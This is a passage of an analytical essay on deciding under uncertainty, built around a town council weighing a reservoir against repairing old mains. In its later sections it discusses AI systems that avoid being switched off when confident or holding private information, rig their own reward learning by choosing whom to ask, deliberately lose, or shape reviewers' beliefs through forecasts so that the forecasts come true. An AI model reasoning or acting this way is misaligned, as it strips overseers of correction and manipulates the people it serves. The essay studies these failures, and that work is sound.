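Bounds may also need to be wider than anyone realises. A tree of consultations covers only the questions people think to ask, and Stone Age people could not have asked how their choices would affect the internet. If the council's tree omits a question that could reverse the verdict, the calculated bounds are wrong, and the only safe bounds may be 0 and 1.

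An agent can know what to do without knowing which option is best. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One gives partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of the uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0. The doctor should therefore prescribe the drug that gives partial relief, even though one of the others is certainly better.

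The council could be in a similar position. Suppose A will score 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise, and B will score 0.6 or 0.45 with equal probability, independently of A. A has a 0.4 chance of being the best option, compared with 0.3 each for B and doing nothing. But A's expected score is 0.48 and B's is 0.525, so the council should choose B, repairing the mains, if it wants the highest expected score.

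The council may be unable to give exact probabilities. Suppose it can say only that A's chance of scoring 0.9 is between 0.3 and 0.6, and that B's chance of scoring 0.6 is between 0.4 and 0.7. A's expected score is then between 0.41 and 0.62, and B's is between 0.51 and 0.555. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes three responses to such imprecise beliefs:

- It may be indeterminate what the council ought to do. Greaves tentatively accepts this view for cases of cluelessness.
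- The council may choose any option that comes out best under some of the probabilities it considers reasonable. Andreas Mogensen worries that almost everything then becomes permissible.
- The council may choose the option with the highest *worst expected* score. This is B, because 0.51 is higher than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

So even a cautious council can act if it has some information about probabilities. Paralysis came from looking only at the worst possible outcome.

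Probabilities are harder to use when the uncertainty is about morality itself. William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a rule that multiplies each moral theory's rating of an option by the agent's confidence in that theory, then adds the results. Suppose building the reservoir rates 0.4 above doing nothing on a theory based on supply, and 0.3 below on a theory based on fair tariffs. With 40% confidence in the first theory and 60% in the second, the total is 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02, and the council does nothing. But nobody has a common unit for the two theories. If one unit on the supply theory's scale equals two on the other's, the total is 0.32 − 0.18 = +0.14, and the council builds the reservoir.

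In this example, we assumed that doing nothing scores exactly 0.5. In reality, doing nothing is risky too, because old mains leak and droughts come whether or not the council votes. If doing nothing could score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, a council following the worst-case rule would choose B and repair the mains, because B's lowest score is 0.45.

An agent can become paralysed again if it treats the default as zero and measures every other option against it. B could score 0.45 when doing nothing would have scored 0.6, so switching to B could lose 0.15. Given the same information, an agent that compares worst possible *changes* therefore does nothing, while one that compares worst possible *outcomes* repairs the mains. The agent that compares changes has, in effect, decided that harms from inaction don't count against it.

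### When another round is worth the delay

The remaining premise is that waiting doesn't help. Another round of deliberation is valuable if it might change what the council does. Its value is the expected score of the best choice after the round, minus the expected score of the best choice now.

Under the exact probabilities given earlier, the council would choose B, with an expected score of 0.525. If one more round revealed A's final score for certain, the council would build the reservoir in the 40% of cases where that score is 0.9 and repair the mains in the rest. Its expected score would then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.525 = 0.675, an increase of 0.15. The council should therefore wait for the round if the delay would lower the expected score by less than 0.15.

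A real round would reveal less. The council prefers building the reservoir to repairing the mains only if the reservoir's chance of scoring 0.9 is above 0.464. That chance is now 0.4, and the round is equally likely to move it to 0.6 or 0.2. At 0.6 the council would build the reservoir and expect 0.62, and at 0.2 it would repair the mains and expect 0.525. The average is 0.5725, which is 0.0475 more than the council would expect from repairing the mains without the round. If each month of leaks lowers the score by 0.01, it is worth waiting four months for this round but not five.

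If the round can only move the chance to 0.45 or 0.35, it is worth nothing on its own, because the council would choose B either way. But looking only one round ahead can make the council stop too soon. Two such rounds will raise the chance to 0.5 a quarter of the time. A is then worth 0.55, 0.025 more than B, so the two rounds together are worth about 0.006.

These calculations require calibrated forecasts of a verdict that nobody observes. A council that has only bounds can still put an upper limit on the value of further thought, because no number of extra rounds can improve on the current choice by more than its largest possible regret. Suppose A's upper bound drops to 0.54 and B's to 0.53. Doing nothing can then fall short of the best option by at most 0.04, so a further round that would reduce the payoff by 0.05 isn't worthwhile.

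Reversible steps can reduce the loss from waiting. The council could buy the land for the reservoir and drill test holes, at a net loss of 0.02 if it later sells the land. If the drilling reveals A's final score, the council can expect 0.655 instead of 0.525. Without the purchase, someone else might build on the site while the council waits, and the council would lose the option it was trying to assess.

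This reply doesn't help an agent that follows the worst-case rule. If the council drills, it might learn that A is bad and do nothing, for a total of 0.48 after deducting 0.02 for drilling. That is less than the 0.5 it would get by doing nothing without drilling, so the agent refuses to drill. For the same reason, it refuses another round of deliberation if that round carries any penalty. The worst-case rule can therefore prevent an agent from gathering the information that would let it act.

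The waiting strategy in *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it gathers resources for them, and that people are content to let it leave larger questions open. But if an AI kept one group's options open by taking resources from other people, those people could not reverse the step and might lose options of their own.

### Uncertainty as a reason to leave the switch alone

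An uncertain agent can also let someone else decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a robot wants what its human user wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the user free to switch the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the user, with switching off worth 0. A user who knows U lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off in every case, and it is strictly better than both on average if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

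Compared with doing nothing, the reservoir is worth +0.4 with probability 0.4 and −0.3 otherwise. A robot that just builds it gets an average of −0.02. A robot that defers to a user who knows the answer gets an average of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The council's reviewer doesn't know the final verdict, so this version of the game is too optimistic. Suppose the reviewer makes the right decision 80% of the time:

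| Robot's probability that the reservoir is good | Expected value of building | Expected value of deferring | Accuracy the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.09 | Above 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.28 | Above 92% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 100%, for a tie |

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the reviewer has to be. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds more generally that the robot never disables its switch if the user is fully rational, but that if the user makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The row for 0.9 shows that uncertainty isn't always sufficient.

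Private information can also make deference the wrong choice, even when the user reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an AI seeking the best result for a rational user should sometimes avoid shutdown in such cases. For example, the robot may have drilling results that prove the reservoir is good. A reviewer who can't see them and still expects −0.02 will switch the robot off, and both will lose 0.4.

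*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. The AI might not value learning, like the worst-case agent that refuses to drill, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

### After the agent has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot in the off-switch game defers because it can learn about U from the user's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has that reason to defer. It may still be uncertain about U, but asking won't reduce the uncertainty, so it does whatever has the highest expected value.

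The effect begins before the robot has learned everything. Suppose the reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, tells the robot not to build. If the robot had assigned a probability of 0.4 to the reservoir being good, Bayes' rule lowers that to 0.14, and the robot agrees not to build. If it had assigned 0.9, the probability falls only to 0.69. Building still has an expected value of 0.18, so the robot would prefer to build despite the objection.

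In an iterative scheme, people keep learning too. A reviewer who has nothing more to tell the robot today may reach a new view after three more rounds. Deferring to that later reviewer is valuable as long as the robot can't predict the change. A robot that could forecast the final verdict better than any reviewer it will meet would not have this reason to defer, even if its forecast were uncertain.

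This would be harmless if the forecast were sound. But suppose the robot's list of possible values leaves out the river downstream. More evidence could then raise its confidence in the reservoir to 0.99, and it would attribute the reviewer's objections about the river to human error. The off switch is most useful in this situation, but the robot's calculations would give it no reason to let itself be switched off.

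A designer could instead make obedience part of the AI's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to adjust an AI's goal in this way could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. People must be able to turn the AI off safely. The AI must neither block nor force its own shutdown, and it must pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time. An AI with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equal, as with A and doing nothing when their bounds overlap. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so a designer could place obedience above every benefit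 of a reservoir.

Absolute priorities can bring back paralysis. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that an agent with an absolute moral constraint would have to minimise the risk of violating it, whatever it had to sacrifice, which seems fanatical. Likewise, an AI that put obedience above everything else would give up the whole water supply to reduce its chance of ignoring a shutdown order by one in a million. Disregarding risks that small would let it act more freely, but if it took a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk, it would have a 63% chance of disobeying at least once.

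## How acting on early verdicts can mislead

If the council stops waiting and builds the plan with the highest score so far, it will tend to overestimate that plan, even if its scores are right on average. An AI system that acts for the council can cause further trouble, because its actions and predictions may change the deliberation that is supposed to guide it.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the council receives 100 plans, each of which would score exactly 0.5 after unlimited deliberation. The early scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of the scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but there is a 90% chance that at least one is above 0.7. The council builds the plan with the highest early score, which is 0.75 on average, or 0.25 too high.

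*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. With errors of the same size, the winner among three plans looks about 0.08 better than it is, the winner among 30 about 0.20, and the winner among 1,000 about 0.32. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

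The curse is weaker when the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations. If the plans' final scores also had a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner of 100 would look about 0.18 better than it is, but it would also be about 0.18 better than the average plan. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice need not be bad, and that the mistake is believing the winner's score. That belief matters if the council compares the score with a fixed threshold, or uses it to decide whether another round of deliberation is worth the delay.

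Averaging doesn't remove the bias if each number in the average was chosen as the higher of two scores. Suppose the council can repair or replace the main in each of 1,000 streets, and both options would finally score 0.5 everywhere. With the same errors as before, the higher early score in each street has an expected value of 0.556, and so does the mean over all 1,000 streets. The water plan's score has the same problem, because its drought score is the higher of the reservoir's and the pipeline's scores. If both of those would finally be 0.5, the drought score will be 0.056 too high on average. It has a weight of 0.5, so the plan's total will be 0.028 too high on average.

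If every plan's early interval is guaranteed to contain its final score, then the winner's is too, however the winner was selected. A 95% confidence interval contains the final score for 95% of all plans, but it can miss more often for the winner, which isn't a typical plan. Among the 100 equally good plans, the winner's 95% interval would contain its final score only about 8% of the time.

### Shrinking noisy scores

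The usual correction pulls each score towards what the council would have expected before seeing it. Suppose the plans' final scores are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation s, and an early score V contains an error with standard deviation e. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected score

m + s²/(s² + e²) × (V − m).

For the 100 equally good plans, s is 0 and the formula moves every score to 0.5, the correct value. If all errors are the same size, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which plan wins.

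Moving scores toward the average can change which plan wins when some scores are noisier than others. Let m be 0.5 and s be 0.1. A careful review has an error of 0.05, so the formula keeps 80% of a plan's distance from the average. A quick review has an error of 0.2, so the formula keeps only 20%. A carefully reviewed plan with a score of 0.62 drops to 0.596, while a quickly reviewed plan with a score of 0.80 drops to 0.56. The second plan would have needed a score of 0.98 to tie.

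Now suppose the council has 15 carefully reviewed plans and 15 quickly reviewed ones. On average, the highest-scoring carefully reviewed plan will score about 0.69 and have a true value of 0.66. The highest-scoring quickly reviewed plan will score about 0.89 and have a true value of 0.58. A council that trusts the raw scores will therefore usually pick the worse of the two. This mistake is easy to make in the early stages of an iterative scheme, because at any moment some plans have been through more rounds than others.

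The council has to know m, s and e to use the formula. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious what prior to use in such cases. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. The best correction also depends on the goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats estimating the winner's value and minimising regret as separate objectives that can require different methods.

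The council could estimate e by having two teams score the same plans separately and comparing the results, but this reveals only errors the teams don't share. Suppose half of the 100 equally good plans include a reservoir, and everyone overrates reservoirs by 0.1. A reservoir plan then wins about 94% of the time. As *Decision System Engineering* points out, when options carry different biases, the winner is selected for its bias as well as its luck. Having a new team score the winner again would remove the luck but not the bias.

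### Choosing which parent to ask

So far the council's choice has not affected the final verdict. But an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to change what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Becoming a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1.

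Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother, and so chooses a goal while seeming to learn one.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. They then define two properties:

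- A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about the environment.

If μ stands for a possible environment, the second condition requires

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

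Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse can fail. The child's beliefs about the parents decide which kind of process this is:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
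| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When each parent answers by tossing a separate coin, the child can't, on average, push the outcome towards banking. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asked, not on any fact about the right career.

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose an action that is certain to lose reward. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse for both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice if it follows its best policy. Any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the goals.

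They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent never asked either of them. Its goal therefore remained an even mixture of the doctor's goal and one that rewarded money, so it took the money and counted a reward of 4.9. Its reward under the doctor's goal alone was −0.1.

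An unriggable process can go wrong too. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal becomes a win for the other side. Either way, its goal has an even chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

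Calibrated forecasts of a verdict therefore don't show that the forecaster didn't influence the verdict. In an unriggable process, the agent's expected goal is a martingale whatever the agent does, and the chess player's goal meets this condition. But in the riggable case, a child who intends to ask the mother can forecast "banker" with complete confidence and be right.

An assistant on the water plan could have the same opportunity. Suppose the reviewer will end up favouring the reservoir if they read the drought records first, and the mains if they read the river survey first. If the assistant is rewarded for carrying out the final verdict, and the reservoir is easier to deliver than the mains, it has a reason to show the reviewer the drought records first.

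### The sealed envelope and its critics

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write one itself. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

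Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an unriggable one have to decide a great deal in advance. This is a drawback for amplification, reward modelling and debate, which all rely on people who keep giving judgments while the system learns.

Unriggable processes that are still influenceable are fragile. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 follow-up, Armstrong imagines that the child finds a parent's diary before asking anyone. If the diary shows that the mother will say "banker", the chance of that answer rises to 1 if the child asks her but stays at 1/2 if the child asks the father, so the child can rig the result by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change both chances equally.

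Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in an exchange with Armstrong that an AI with a fixed prior over people's preferences has no reason to rig its learning relative to that prior. Armstrong agreed, provided that the prior and the updates concern things the AI can't influence, but he pointed out that many rules only seem to meet this condition. For example, an AI could start with even odds on whether people want cake or death and update on what its programmer says, but it might be able to control those statements.

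The researcher Koen Holtman raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper. Suppose it is certain that an AI's goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing the AI does can change this goal, so the learning process is unriggable, but the AI still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman therefore thought that the mathematical approach was most likely a dead end, though unriggability might be worth having.

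Holtman's own approach, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), is to change how the agent plans. The agent works out the best action in a model deliberately different from the real world, then takes that action in the real world. One version suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate people and gives them a terminal through which they can keep improving its goal, which the envelope does not allow. However, the designers have to build the right difference into the model.

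More recent guarantees do not cover this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that sees a person's actions but not their preferences. The preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier rounds. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences do respond to earlier rounds, as a reviewer's views would after several rounds of advice.

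### Predictions that change the deliberation

Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity would deliberate about its values before making irreversible choices. AI systems would have to keep the world safe in the meantime. They might also be able to predict the conclusion long before people reached it.

In an online exchange, the commenter steven0461 doubted that such a period would be needed. A system that protects the reflection has to block harmful influences on people's thinking and let helpful ones through. He argued that any system able to tell them apart already understands how people's values would develop well enough to take shortcuts to the answer. For example, someone might complain that it's unfair for them to have less influence just because they hate posting on Facebook. If the system keeps correcting for such complaints,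 the reflection becomes a "stage performance" of a conclusion the system has already calculated. If it doesn't, some undesirable dynamic may decide the future.

Vladimir Nesov replied by defending a different version of the idea. An AI could run a civilisation somewhat like an author who writes a story without a plan and follows the characters wherever they lead. With little computation, the AI could predict roughly what the people would eventually decide, then use that prediction to improve the story from the start or to summarise some parts so that nobody had to live through them. Nesov thought people's decisions would remain their own even if the AI could foresee them, because their own thinking would still determine the outcome. steven0461 answered that some other process might reach the same conclusion with less suffering or waste.

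His argument is strongest for subtle influences. A council can ban bribery without knowing whether the reservoir is a good idea, and a system could likewise prevent wars and blackmail without predicting what conclusion the reflection will reach. But the system would need a much better understanding of people's values to decide which persuasive speeches to suppress.

Nesov's proposal requires predictions that stay accurate after people or the AI act on them, but accuracy alone can't show that their influence was harmless. Suppose that without any forecast, there is a 0.56 probability that the council would approve the reservoir after deliberating. If the AI announces a high forecast, people stop looking for faults in the dam, and the probability rises to 0.9. If it announces a low one, engineers stop working on the design, and the probability falls to 0.2. The AI would be perfectly calibrated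 whether it announced 0.9 or 0.2.

Rewarding the AI for accuracy would favour the more predictable outcome. The expected squared error of a calibrated forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.2. If the AI kept a forecast of 0.56 private, its expected error would be about 0.25. So the AI has a reason to announce 0.9 whether or not the dam is sound.

In other cases, no forecast the AI announces would be accurate. Suppose a forecast above 0.5 alarms opponents enough to lower the chance of approval to 0.3, while a forecast of 0.5 or below makes them complacent and raises the chance to 0.7.

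Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes training in which a forecast earns reward partly for matching the next forecast. The final forecast must be checked against what happened, because otherwise the AI could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with one another. A long reflection has no such final check, and people may have reached their conclusion because the AI predicted it.

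A correct prediction of a later belief is a reason to adopt that belief now only if the later belief will be better founded. Someone who knows that a machine will convince them tomorrow that the moon is made of green cheese shouldn't start believing it today. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* raised a similar point about values, asking why anyone should care now about values that appear only at the end of a long reflection, unless they already care about how that reflection turns out.

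The council could keep one group of reviewers from seeing the forecast. If that group approves the reservoir 56% of the time and the group that sees the forecast approves it 90% of the time, the forecast must be affecting approvals. But the council can't tell from this comparison which group is right, because a forecast can also contain information that the isolated reviewers lack.

### Testing three safeguards

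Fixing the process in advance prevents the agent from choosing an easier goal by altering the rules, but it also preserves early mistakes. If the council's list of questions leaves out the river downstream, a reviewer who notices the river in the third round can't add it. If reviewers can add questions, though, an assistant may be able to influence which ones they add.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which fixed preferences become entrenched. An AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which changes his rating of conspiracy content from −100 to +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as they come loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on.

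Holding the AI to Bob's first preferences prevents this if he starts out opposed to such content. If he already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will pull him back to them whenever he changes his mind. Retraining the AI on his latest views may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is.

The council could insulate the process from the agent by telling its AI to follow the verdict the reviewer would have reached if the AI had never existed. Suppose that verdict is 0.56 in favour of the reservoir, but the AI drills test holes and finds cracked rock. The reviewer would give the plan 0.1 after seeing the results, but the imagined reviewer never sees them, so the AI is still supposed to build the dam. The council would rather shield the reviewer's values from the AI and still let the reviewer learn from its findings, but a single score doesn't separate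 values from facts.

A ban on influence can also bring back paralysis. Carroll and colleagues tested an objective that forbids the AI to change how people's preferences would have developed without it. In most of their examples, the only acceptable policy was to do nothing. They also proposed a milder rule that allows influence if every version of the person, before and after the influence, rates the result at least as highly as inaction. This rule also leaves only inaction in Bob's case, because his two versions disagree about everything the AI could show him.

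Armstrong gives an example of influence that most people would accept. Someone dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries, and an AI gently persuades them to try some. An AI that forced heroin on the same person might also end up with their approval. A rule against all influence would forbid both, and a rule that relies on later approval would allow both. To allow only the first, a designer has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, which is part of what the deliberation was supposed to settle.

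*Acting only on conclusions that stay stable across stages* filters out fresh noise, but a conclusion can hold steady for several stages and still change later, and some errors persist. Suppose each of the 100 equally good plans in the earlier example has an error with two parts. One has a standard deviation of 0.08 and stays the same at every stage. The other has a standard deviation of 0.06 and is drawn afresh each time. Together they have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the council picks the plan with the highest average score over four stages, the winner still looks 0.21 better than it is, compared with 0.25 after one stage. Averaging over more stages never brings the figure below 0.20.

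The AI can also make a verdict stable by influencing the people who might challenge it. After it announces its forecast of 0.9, people stop looking for faults in the dam, so they raise no new objections and the verdict stays the same from one stage to the next. A council that waited for three unchanged verdicts would then approve the reservoir because people had stopped examining it.
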